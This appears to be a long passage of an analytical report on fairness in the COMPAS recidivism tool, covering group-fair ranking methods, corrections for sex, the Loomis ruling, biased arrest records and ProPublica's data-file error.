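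The algorithm then builds a new list from the top. It fills each position with the best remaining person from either group, or with the best remaining member of the protected group when the test requires one. The order within each group stays the same.

Zehlike and colleagues tried this on about 18,000 COMPAS records, with the lowest-risk people first. They imagined that the first 1,000 might be considered for a pardon or a reduced sentence:

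| Protected group | Share of file | Share of first 1,000 by score | Share after adjustment | Largest drop for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51% | 25% | 46% | 319 places |
| Men | 81% | 73% | 77% | 161 places |
| Women | 19% | 28% | 28% | 1 place |

The adjustment for race changes who gets about 210 of the 1,000 places. It stops at 46 percent because the test allows a shortfall that could be due to chance.

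Women already had more than their proportional share of the low-risk places, and the method only sets a minimum share, so it had almost no effect on them. Another method, which matches the protected group's scores to everyone else's, cut women's share from 28 to 19 percent. About 90 women would have lost a chance at a pardon, even though women were the protected group in that run.

The researchers write that qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons, and they do not claim that every group is owed an equal share. Whoever uses the method has to judge those reasons first, because "the algorithm itself cannot determine if the grounds were appropriate or not." For COMPAS, the researchers took ProPublica's finding of bias as settled.

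### How far one person can fall

A drop of 319 places matters to the person who falls. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, measure the worst drop by dividing a person's new rank by their original rank. A new ranking has an underranking of 2 if nobody falls to more than twice their original rank. Someone who was 10th could then fall as far as 20th, and someone who was 100th as far as 200th.

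Some loss is provably unavoidable. Suppose a rule reserves 19 percent of every stretch of the list for women, and the original list opens with a long run of men. Men can fill only 81 percent of the places, so the last man in that run must fall to about 1 / 0.81 = 1.23 times his original rank. If the rule reserved 55 percent for Black defendants and the list opened with people of other races, the figure would be 1 / 0.45 = 2.2.

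Gorantla and colleagues ranked defendants in the COMPAS data, again with the lowest risk first. They varied the required share of women from about 4 to 39 percent and looked at the first 20, 40 and 100 places. Requiring more women pushed some men further down the list. The same happened when Black defendants were the protected group. Their own algorithm balanced representation and individual losses better than two earlier methods, including the one by Zehlike and colleagues.

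The two studies differ on how many women appear near the top of the low-risk list. In one, women held 28 percent of the first 1,000 places. In the other, they held less than 19 percent of the first 100, below their overall share of 19 percent. The samples differ, and Gorantla and colleagues describe their scores as predictions of violence. Ties may also matter, because if hundreds of people share the lowest decile, the first 100 places depend on how the software orders them. A finding about the top 100 of a COMPAS list therefore deserves little weight unless the ranking uses scores finer than deciles.

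### When prior arrests count as a legitimate difference

Requiring a fixed share of each group means treating every difference between groups as something to remove. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) try to remove only the part of the difference that race and sex cause. They also consider race and sex together, because a list can have the right share of women and the right share of Black people but too few Black women.

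In the model of COMPAS, race and sex affect the number of prior arrests, and all three affect the decile score. The method estimates these effects and then recalculates each person's score as if everyone belonged to the least privileged group. The analyst must first decide whether prior arrests are a legitimate reason for scores to differ. If they are, each person keeps their actual number of arrests; otherwise, the method adjusts the arrests as well.

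As an invented example, suppose that being Black rather than white adds one prior arrest on average, that each arrest adds 0.3 to the score, and that being Black adds a further 0.5 directly. If Black defendants are the reference group, a white defendant's score of 1 becomes 1.5 when prior arrests are treated as a legitimate influence on the score, and 1.8 when they are not. A Black defendant's score of 1 stays the same in both cases.

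Yang and colleagues used 4,162 Black and white defendants with at least one prior arrest. They sorted them from low to high risk, to prioritize people for release or for supportive services, and looked at the first 500, 1,000 and 1,500:

| | Share of the data | Share of the top places, original order |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% |
| White women | 6% | 7–8% |
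| Black women | 10% | 8–10% |

Treating prior arrests as legitimate raised the shares of Black men and Black women and left no white men in the first 500. Treating prior arrests as a product of discrimination left no white men or women in the first 500. But the groups' shares of the first 1,000 and 1,500 were then close to their shares of the data.

The fairness method oddly leaves white defendants out of the first 500 places in the list, probably because the scores are coarse. The model adds the same amount to every score in a group, so in the example, even the smaller adjustment of 0.5 puts every white defendant with a score of 1 behind every Black defendant with the same score. Finer scores would mix the groups more.

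Both corrected lists also had a higher rKL than the original, which means they were less fair by this measure, which two of the three researchers had proposed in 2016. Yang and colleagues say they expected this because their method gives Black men a larger share of the top places than they have in the data as a whole.

The model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out age. As in the dispute over ProPublica's regression, some of age's effect on the scores then counts as an effect of race, and the method removes it even when it treats prior arrests as a legitimate reason for score differences. The reported loss, 3 to 10 percent of the total score among the people selected, is in COMPAS points, so it does not measure how many of the people who moved up went on to reoffend.

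Yang and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to treat a factor such as prior arrests as legitimate, because doing so leads to less correction. This is a moral position that cannot be settled with the data.

### Ranking without dividing people into groups

Age poses a different problem, because any division into age groups is arbitrary. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, a paper from November 2026, avoid dividing people up. They compare every pair and count how often the older person has the higher position and how often the younger one does. Their fairness measure is

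φ = 1 − |pairs in one direction − pairs in the other| / all pairs

A φ of 1 means that age and position have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. The algorithm swaps adjacent entries in the list until φ reaches a chosen target. The researchers prove that no other method can reach the target by reversing fewer pairs.

When the 7,214 COMPAS defendants are ranked by decile score, φ starts at 0.72. Raising it to 1 would require reversing about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs of defendants. When the penalty for a reversal depends on the difference in scores, the algorithm reached a given level of fairness with a lower penalty than the rival methods, including Zehlike and colleagues' method with defendants split at the median age.

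An age-neutral list may not be desirable for a risk score. Younger defendants in Broward reoffended much more often than older ones, so such a list would discard one of the best predictors available. Ferrara and colleagues warn that their measure does not guarantee calibration and that users must check whether it suits the purpose.

With two groups, the measure depends on how often a randomly chosen member of one outranks a randomly chosen member of the other, regardless of their outcomes. For the COMPAS labels, with ties counted as half, a Black defendant outranks a white defendant 62 percent of the time, and a woman outranks a man 48 percent of the time. These figures are easier to interpret than rND, and they show which group tends to rank higher.

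### Which end of the list is the benefit

Ranking-based fairness methods come from settings where everyone wants to be at the top, but the COMPAS studies differ in which defendants they put there. Zehlike and colleagues and Yang and colleagues put the lowest-risk people first and attach a benefit to those places. Gorantla and colleagues do the same in their main tests, then reverse the list and limit the protected group's share instead of guaranteeing a minimum. Yang and Stoyanovich assume that a higher place is better but do not say which way they sorted the COMPAS scores. Ferrara and colleagues also assume that a higher place is better, and they put the highest-risk defendants first.

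The direction of the list makes no difference to φ, because reversing the list reverses every pair. It affects rND only by changing which end gets more weight. Direction matters most for a guaranteed minimum, because a minimum share for Black defendants means more releases if the list starts with the lowest risk and more detentions if it starts with the highest. For an agency that offers drug treatment to its highest-risk clients, the high-risk end would be the favorable one.

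### Is an equal share owed?

The main objection to these ranking-based measures is Northpointe's argument about base rates. If police arrest one group more often, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out, that group's scores for predicted arrest must be higher on average for a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Equal representation and calibration by group therefore conflict whenever recorded outcomes differ between groups.

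Defenders of rank-position measures reply that the records may be biased. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues give this as a central reason to intervene in rankings, because data can reflect past discrimination. A list that matches biased arrest records will repeat their error, and no measure that relies on those records will detect it. Rank-position measures don't use recorded outcomes, so they at least avoid that dependence.

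rND does not use reoffending records, so it cannot correct for bias in them. Equal shares by race would be justified only if bias accounted for the whole difference in recorded reoffending. If it accounted for half, the correct list would still have unequal shares, and rND would count the remaining difference as unfair.

This reply is harder to make for sex. Anyone making it would have to show that the authorities charge men too readily, or women too rarely, by enough to explain an 11-point gap in base rates. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues tested men and women in turn as the protected group but did not argue this. An equal share is easier to justify when the list is used to distribute something people should get regardless of risk, such as help with housing, than when it is used to decide whom to detain.

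## Scoring women and men differently

In Broward County, women got COMPAS scores one to two points higher than men with the same recorded risk. An agency could correct this by adding sex to the formula, building a separate scale for women or setting a higher cut-off for them. Comparing each woman only with other women, as Northpointe's software did by default in 2012, would probably make the problem worse.

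### Where sex can enter the score

Adding sex to the formula lowers every woman's raw score by a fixed amount, estimated from reoffending data. Women keep the same order among themselves but move down relative to men. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor writing for the review site Jotwell in 2020, says that several risk tools already give men a higher score for being male. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, cites Virginia's sentencing guidelines, under which being male lowers a person's chance of avoiding prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's statement that risk tools do not use gender is therefore too broad.

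Separate norms apply later, when the software converts the raw score into a decile. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, men make up 5,681 of the 7,381 people in Northpointe's composite norm group, so its cut-points mostly reflect men's scores. On those cut-points, a woman with a raw score of −0.3 gets a 5. If women's raw scores tended to be lower, and every cut-point for an all-female group were therefore 0.2 lower, the same raw score would get a 6.

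The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* says that COMPAS offers several norm groups so that agencies can control the "relative meaning" of deciles. A female norm group shows how a woman compares with other women, which may help an agency with a women-only programme. But about a tenth of the women in the norm group fall in each decile, however rarely they reoffend. Using separate norms for each sex therefore tends to give similar proportions of women and men each score, rather than making women and men with the same score equally likely to reoffend.

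Broward appears to have used one scale for both sexes. However, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* that raw scores in ProPublica's Broward data do not convert to deciles consistently. They noticed this because the software's recommended supervision levels matched the deciles in every case but the raw scores in only 84 percent of cases. The inconsistency could come from the use of more than one norm group or from errors in the file.

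A scale built for women would have its own questions and weights, fitted to data on women. This is the only one of the four approaches that could improve the ranking among women as well as lower their scores. It also needs the most data, and the Broward file has only 498 female reoffenders.

It is unclear whether Northpointe's custom test for women, which Broward did not use, would have solved the problem. Northpointe's 2012 guide lists sixteen scales specific to women, but they all describe needs and make no predictions. Northpointe's 2009 manual names some of them, including employment and finances, educational strengths and history of mental illness. A caseworker might learn more about a woman's circumstances from these scales, but her recidivism score could stay just as high.

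Separate cut-offs for women and men change who gets the higher-risk label without changing the score. They can have the same effect as including a term for sex in the formula. For example, subtracting two points from every woman's score and then labelling everyone with 5 or more as higher-risk selects the same people as a cut-off of 7 for women and 5 for men.

### Equal predictive values with two cut-offs

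In the gender notebook of Elements of Data Science, Allen Downey calculated the cut-offs that would give the label the same predictive values for women and men. Downey used the values for the whole dataset as targets, which were 61.4 percent for the higher-risk label and 68.8 percent for the low-risk label. Downey labels people higher-risk if they score above a threshold, so ProPublica's cut-off of 5 corresponds to a threshold of 4.

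For men, a threshold of 3.37 meets the first target and 3.40 meets the second. For women, the thresholds are 6.88 and 6.83. A single threshold for each sex therefore nearly meets both targets, though this isn't guaranteed in general. Downey chooses 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women.

These scores are whole numbers, so fractional thresholds such as 3.4 come from interpolating between them. Applied literally, the thresholds would mean labelling every man who scores 5 or more and a random 60 percent of men who score 4, along with every woman who scores 8 or more and a random 20 percent of women who score 7. A county could avoid this random selection by setting its cut-offs on the raw scores.

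Downey gives the new error rates, from which the other new figures follow:

| | Women, one cut-off | Men, one cut-off | Women, separate cut-offs | Men, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with higher-risk label | 42% | 47% | 15% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 32.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| False negative rate | 39.2% | 37.1% | 74.2% | 31.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 51% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
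| Negative predictive value | 76% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| Within-group AUC of the label | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

After the change, the comparison by sex shows the same pattern as the comparison by race, but with larger gaps. Predictive values now match, but men who do not reoffend are more than four times as likely to get the higher-risk label as women who do not reoffend. Nearly three quarters of the women who reoffend get the low-risk label. The label also ranks women less well than before, because it now separates only a small group of them from the rest. The AUC of the full decile score within each sex does not change.

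Downey does not calculate xAUC, but these error rates can be put into the formula for a label with two values. The xAUC gap by sex rises from about 0.01 to about 0.37, as it did in the earlier calculation from predictive values.

The new cut-offs mostly move mistakes from one group to the other. The number of women who get the higher-risk label but do not reoffend falls from 288 to about 82, while the number of such men rises from 994 to about 1,199, so the total stays at about 1,280. The number of reoffenders with the low-risk label also barely changes, at about 1,220. The totals stay nearly the same because the cut-offs are set to give both groups the predictive values of the whole file. If they do, the same number of people as before must get the higher-risk label, and the same number must get it wrongly.

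Downey also argues that the current scores make detention decisions less effective than they could be. These two cut-offs would not recover that loss.

A county could instead raise the threshold for women to 6.8 and leave men's labels unchanged. About 380 fewer women would get the higher-risk label, resulting in about 206 fewer false positives and 174 more false negatives. The predictive values would be close, at 61 percent for women and 64 percent for men. The xAUC gap would be about 0.30.

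A new label may change few decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

### Calibration asks for a smaller change

Downey describes the exercise as recalibrating COMPAS, but calibrating scores by group does not guarantee equal predictive values. Men labelled high risk could still reoffend more often than women labelled high risk, because a larger share of those men would score far above the cut-off.

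The two thresholds are 3.4 points apart, but women's scores are only one to two points too high, so the thresholds overcorrect by the standard of equal risk. A woman who scores 6 has about the same recorded risk as a man who scores 4 or 5, but she would get the low-risk label. A man with a 5 would get the higher-risk label, and a man with a 4 probably would too.

Downey's interpolated figures can be used to estimate the effect of a smaller correction. If men got the higher-risk label at 4 and women at 5, the men's false positive rate would be about 44 percent and their false negative rate about 27 percent, while women's rates would not change. The xAUC gap would be about 0.12, and the positive predictive values would still differ, at about 60 percent for men and 51 percent for women. A two-point difference would produce an xAUC gap of roughly 0.2. Calibrating the score by sex would therefore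 sacrifice some of the present balance in error rates, but far less than equal predictive values would require.

### A federal tool with the same problem

Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found a similar pattern in a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders. They examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which leaves out gender. Federal probation officers use it to decide who needs intensive services, not to recommend sentences. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises the study.

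The researchers had expected little evidence of bias by gender. The tool strongly predicted new arrests for both sexes, and risk rose with the score in much the same way. But men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any new crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. In the moderate-risk category, 37 percent of women and 52 percent of men were arrested again.

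Women scored a little lower than men on average, though the two sets of scores overlapped by 87 percent. Men's longer criminal histories accounted for the whole difference in averages. As in Broward, women's shorter records lowered their scores, but not enough to match their lower rate of reoffending.

Skeem and colleagues propose leaving the score and the cut-offs unchanged, but giving officials the reoffending rate for people of the same sex alongside each score. Officials would then know that a "moderate" score means a 37 percent reoffending rate for women and 52 percent for men. This is the least intrusive correction, but it works only if officials pay attention to the percentages, and it still treats men and women differently.

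The finding comes from one tool in the federal system, and few other tools had been tested the same way. Skeem and colleagues also say it is unclear whether tools that include gender overpredict less.

### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS's use of gender. Eric Loomis had received a six-year sentence after the judge looked at his COMPAS scores. He argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, partly because COMPAS took gender into account.

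Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it treated gender as a risk factor. The state said its corrections department gave everyone the same assessment and then compared each person with a norm group of the same gender. John Lightbourne notes in *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools* that Northpointe asked to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused.

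The court allowed COMPAS to use gender without settling how it did so. The justices reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that didn't account for gender would misclassify both sexes. They concluded that using gender improved accuracy, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system. They also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender, since the judge had cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record as well as the risk scores.

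The accuracy argument works if sex is an input that lowers women's scores relative to men's. It works poorly for the practice the state described, comparing people with their own sex, because that narrows the difference in scores between men and women even though the difference in reoffending remains. Hellman points out that this practice would also tend to help men. Loomis may therefore have objected to something that lowered his own score.

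The court limited how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry warnings, including four about its accuracy. One of the four is about minority defendants, but none is about women.

The US Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to hear the case. The federal government had advised the Court to decline, partly because the Wisconsin court had not established what role gender played.

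### The equal protection objection

Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional limit on how states may classify people. Slobogin thinks he might well have won with that claim, because courts applying current doctrine are hostile to explicit classification by sex.

American courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a state treats women and men differently. The state must show that the difference in treatment is substantially related to an important objective. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2 percent of young men and 0.18 percent of young women for drunk driving. The court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify restricting all young men because of what a few of them did.

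It is hard to say whether the fit between sex and offending is closer in Broward than it was in Oklahoma. In Broward, 47 percent of men and 36 percent of women faced a new charge, so men's rate was only 1.3 times women's, compared with 11 times in Oklahoma. But the generalisation was true of nearly half of the men in Broward and only one in fifty in Oklahoma. Hellman notes that the Supreme Court has never specified how close the fit must be.

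Lightbourne argues that COMPAS violates equal protection because it judges people by group averages. The Supreme Court has rejected gender stereotypes even when they contain some statistical truth. But every weight in the formula, including those for age and prior arrests, comes from group averages. Objecting to the use of sex in particular therefore requires another reason, such as the long history of laws that restricted women.

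Hellman thinks courts should ask why sex predicts an outcome, as well as how accurately it does so. If past injustice is a likely cause, and using sex would add to that injustice, she thinks courts should presume that the classification is unlawful. Her main example is *Frontiero v. Richardson*, a 1973 case about military benefits. Male service members were more likely than female ones to have a financially dependent spouse, so sex was an accurate guide to dependency. But this was largely because women had been shut out of jobs, and a benefits rule that relied on sex would have made that injustice worse.

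Hellman is unsure whether injustice explains the difference in crime rates between men and women. The evidence linking testosterone to violence is mixed, and differences in how people raise boys and girls may or may not be unjust. She argues that this may not matter if the tool uses sex as an input, because women would benefit and the tool would not compound an injustice against them. She would presume that using sex this way is lawful. She considers female norm groups more suspect because they tend to raise women's scores.

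Slobogin goes further and reads Hellman as implying that leaving sex out would itself compound injustice to women. This is harder to defend, because women's low rate of reoffending does not look like the result of an injustice against them. A tool that ignores it is inaccurate about women but does not clearly add to an earlier wrong. Hellman's principle therefore gives a good reason to allow sex as an input, but a weaker reason to require it.

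### A proposal to exclude gender

Kraft-Buchman's *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, a paper for a UN Women expert group on access to justice, recommends the opposite policy, which is to exclude gender from risk algorithms in every jurisdiction. It also calls for equal error rates for each gender and much smaller gender gaps in prediction.

Kraft-Buchman objects that COMPAS overpredicts reoffending by women, but Skeem and colleagues found the same problem in a tool that excluded gender. COMPAS already has nearly equal error rates by sex in Broward, and correcting the scores for women would make those rates less equal. The paper cites the theorem showing that such conflicts between accurate scores for each group and equal error rates are unavoidable when base rates differ.

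Kraft-Buchman also reports large gender disparities in several other countries, but these figures deserve caution because she describes a risk tool called HART as Dutch, while her own reference places it in Durham, England.

The paper describes the European Union's AI Act as the most comprehensive set of rules, one that treats criminal justice as a high-risk use and requires developers to check for bias across protected characteristics. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

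### Should race get the same treatment?

American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to classifications by race. Hellman writes that states are not allowed to use race to predict recidivism. Slobogin says that the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Buck v. Davis* probably rules out race as a risk factor. A developer may therefore be able to add sex to a formula, but almost certainly cannot add race.

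There is a case for treating sex and race alike as inputs to a risk score. A man with a clean record can object that a term for sex raises his score because of what other men have done, and a Black defendant could say the same of a term for race. Melissa Hamilton found that COMPAS overpredicted violence by Hispanic defendants in Broward County, so a term for ethnicity might have corrected their scores, just as a term for sex would correct women's. Anyone who defends using sex purely because it improves accuracy has to explain why ethnicity shouldn't be used for the same reason.

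The case for treating race and sex differently starts with how much correcting scores for each would achieve. In a separate study of more than 34,000 federal offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white people. Skeem and colleagues conclude that "lumping together race and gender" and avoiding the use of both can do harm.

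In Broward, equalising predictive values by race would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk group. Under Hellman's principle, this is close to the clearest case for a ban, because past injustice is a plausible cause of the difference in recorded reoffending and the correction would add to the effects of that injustice. A correction for sex would instead lower the scores of women, who have historically been the main victims of sex discrimination.

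Hellman's principle could apply more widely than its supporters want. Slobogin notes that it might also count against using criminal history or unemployment, because racial injustice has affected both. He adds that Hellman allows other interests, such as the safety of potential victims, to outweigh this concern. Using criminal history might still be justified on that basis because it predicts reoffending well, but using unemployment might not.

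The different rules for sex and race also limit how well a correction for women could work. Deducting the same amount from every woman's score would probably be too much for white women aged 25 to 45, who reoffended about as often as white men of that age, and too little for some younger women and older Black women. A developer could vary the deduction by age but could not lawfully vary it by race.

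## What arrest records and the Broward sample leave uncertain

Every error rate, predictive value and AUC in this dispute uses a new charge to determine whether someone reoffended, but police never catch many of the people who commit crimes. As Elements of Data Science points out, the chance of a charge depends on the type of crime, whether witnesses cooperate, where police patrol and whom prosecutors pursue, and most of these factors probably vary by race.

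The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug crimes. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. They think enforcement matters less for violent crime. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues cite later research in which arrest rates for violent crime also varied with race.

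Choosing another outcome only partly helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as missed court dates. But people often miss court because of work or transport problems, and Bao and colleagues note that these problems are related to race and class.

### What extra policing does to each measure

An invented example shows how the measures respond. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend. In both groups, 300 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others have the higher-risk label. Police catch half of the reoffenders in B, whatever their label. The table shows what the records say about A under three assumptions:

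| | True values | Police catch 50% in A | Police catch 80% in A | Police catch 80%, and past policing raised A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in A | 50% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate in A | 30% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value in A | 67% | 33% | 53% | 49% |
| AUC, A's reoffenders against B's non-reoffenders | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| AUC, B's reoffenders against A's non-reoffenders | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.525 |

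When police catch 80 percent of reoffenders instead of 50, the predictive value rises by 20 points and the base rate by 15, while the cross-group AUCs hardly change. The false positive rate falls by 5 points, because the extra people caught had been counted as non-reoffenders and most of them had the higher-risk label. Heavier policing after the assessment therefore cannot by itself explain why Black defendants in Broward have the higher false positive rate.

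Heavier policing before the assessment could raise A's false positive rate and create an xAUC gap, because COMPAS counts past arrests. The last column shows what happens if extra policing in earlier years pushed another 100 reoffenders and 100 non-reoffenders in A over the cut-off. A's false positive rate rises to 55 percent, and the xAUC gap is 0.175. The arrest records also make the label look more reliable for A than for B (49 against 33 percent), although it is actually less reliable for A (62 against 67 percent).

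The example assumes that police catch labelled and unlabelled reoffenders equally often. In Broward, high scores could lead to closer supervision, which might expose more offences and make the scores look more accurate than they are.

### How many hidden reoffenders it would take

Nobody knows how many Broward defendants reoffended without a charge. Fogliato and colleagues instead ask how many it would take to overturn a finding. They suppose that some white defendants are hidden reoffenders and, for simplicity, that the records for Black defendants are complete. The corrected false positive rate for white defendants is then

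(recorded false positives − hidden reoffenders labelled higher-risk) / (recorded non-reoffenders − all hidden reoffenders)

One of their cases bears directly on Northpointe's defence that unequal error rates follow from unequal base rates. Suppose white defendants really reoffend as often as Black defendants are recorded as doing. In ProPublica's file, that would require about 296 hidden reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants. The results depend on which label those people had:

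| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, all hidden reoffenders labelled low-risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, hidden reoffenders labelled like recorded ones | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, all hidden reoffenders labelled higher-risk | 4% | 36–37% | 94% |

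Both gaps in error rates remain however the unrecorded reoffenders are split between the risk labels. If they had the same mix of labels as the recorded reoffenders, the gap in false positive rates would widen. COMPAS would also fail Northpointe's own test, because white defendants labelled higher-risk would reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same label. So if biased enforcement accounts for the difference in base rates, the base-rate defence fails.

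Calibration by race is also sensitive to hidden reoffending. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration (p = 0.49), but would fail if there were 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden, 30 hidden white reoffenders would still be enough to make it fail. The AUC for white defendants is 0.69 in the recorded data, but could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if 5 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders.

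These are worst cases, because hidden reoffenders would probably not all share one score. If police missed more offences by Black defendants than by white ones, the corrections would go in the opposite direction. The method can also show that a tool that appears biased may be well calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated white people's risk of rearrest. It would pass the calibration test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white people in the data had reoffended without being arrested.

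The finding about women is more robust. Even if the records included every man who reoffended, about one in four of the women labelled higher-risk who had no new charge (73 of 288) would have to have reoffended without a recorded charge for the label to have the same predictive value for women as for men.

### The error in the two-year file

Some of the uncertainty comes from how ProPublica processed the data. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people if they had a new charge and dropped them if they didn't. Of two people assessed in October 2014, it would keep one who was charged in January 2015 and drop one who was never charged again.

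Barenstein found the mistake in 2019 by plotting assessment dates. The file had 998 reoffenders too many, 44 percent more than the 2,253 who belonged there. Removing them gives these figures:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 68.8% | 76.1% |
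| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rate is identical because the correction removes no non-reoffenders. The false negative rate barely changes because 62 percent of the removed reoffenders had the higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of those who remained. The ROC curves overlap for the same reasons. But the recorded reoffending rate falls at every decile score, so the calibration curves shift downwards.

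The correction also makes the label look less useful. In the corrected file, the label is right for about 66 percent of defendants, while calling everyone low risk would be right for about 64 percent. In the original file, calling everyone low risk would be right for 55 percent.

Barenstein gives corrected tables by race but only the total numbers of women and men. Since everyone removed was a reoffender, those totals are enough to correct the base rates by sex. The predictive values by sex are estimates that assume each sex's false negative rate stayed the same:

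| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, original | 51% | 39% | 36% | 47% |
| Base rate, corrected | 43% | 30% | 26% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value, original | 63% | 59% | 51% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value, corrected | 55% | 49% | about 40% | about 55% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, and the xAUC gap by race for the two labels is 0.21 in both files. Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values is weaker, because the racial gap in those values grows from 4 points in the original file to 6 in the other. The 95 percent interval for the 6-point gap is about 2 to 10 points, whereas the interval in the original file just included zero. The gap by sex grows from 12 to about 15 points.

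Northpointe and Flores and colleagues missed the error as well, so the reoffending rates they published are also too high.

### Two figures for high-risk women

ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, while Downey's tables for Elements of Data Science give 51.3 percent for women with the higher-risk label. The correction helps explain the difference.

ProPublica's figure comes from the larger survival sample, which kept recent non-reoffenders as well as recent reoffenders. "High risk" in that analysis almost certainly means a score of 8 to 10, since it treated low, medium and high as separate categories. Downey's figure covers scores of 5 to 10 in the uncorrected file.

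The file error explains why ProPublica's figure is the lower one, even though its stricter cut-off should give a higher rate of reoffending. The corrected rate for women scoring 5 to 10 is about 40 percent, below the 47.5 percent for women in the high category. The men's rates fit the same explanation, at about 55 percent for scores of 5 to 10 and 61.2 percent for the high category. The best estimate is therefore that about four in ten women with the higher-risk label faced a new charge, rather than five in ten.

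### People in custody

Broward courts had the scores when they decided whom to hold in jail, where a person has little chance to reoffend. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because reoffending can be observed only among people someone chose to release.

Suppose 100 defendants score 9 and a judge detains 40 of them, of whom 75 percent would have reoffended. If half of the 60 released defendants reoffend, the recorded reoffending rate for that score is 50 percent, but it would have been 60 percent if everyone had been released. If judges are better at identifying people who would reoffend in one group than in another, this gap will differ between the groups, and a tool could look miscalibrated when it is not.

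ProPublica excluded time in custody from its follow-up and required non-reoffenders to have two years at liberty. This makes the follow-up fairer but does not show what detained people would have done. It also removes people who served long sentences for the original offence. About nine in ten non-reoffenders assessed before mid-January 2014 had two years outside custody, compared with about 71 percent of those assessed near 1 April. Barenstein tried an earlier cut-off to reduce this problem, and the base rate hardly changed, at 36.3 percent.

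The score may also affect the outcome it is meant to predict. Barenstein cites a 2018 working paper by Cowgill that used the Broward data and found that crossing the boundary between two risk categories affected bail decisions, and that longer detention influenced reoffending.

Researchers have ways to estimate the missing outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could use these defendants' outcomes to estimate those of similar people in jail. The error rates and predictive values from ProPublica's file are not adjusted in this way.

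### How missing outcomes distort rankings in medicine

Medical records are incomplete in a similar way, because doctors test only some patients and researchers often count the rest as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied how this affects the xAUC gap.

They simulated two groups of patients, one at higher risk, in which ten characteristics determined exactly who was ill. They trained one model on the true illnesses and another on test results that missed some of them, then tested both against the true illnesses. When doctors under-tested the higher-risk group, the second model's AUC and xAUC gaps grew as more cases went undetected. When doctors under-tested the lower-risk group, its AUC gap stayed at 0.01 or below and its xAUC gap between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the first model's results. The higher-risk group contains most of the illness,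 so missing its cases removes more of the positive cases the model learns from.

The gaps could also grow when people with the same characteristics had different risks depending on their group. Unequal testing produced no gap when the two groups were identical.

Chang and colleagues studied records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston medical centre and found that Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to get several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This does not prove that Black patients were under-tested, since the two groups' medical needs may have differed.

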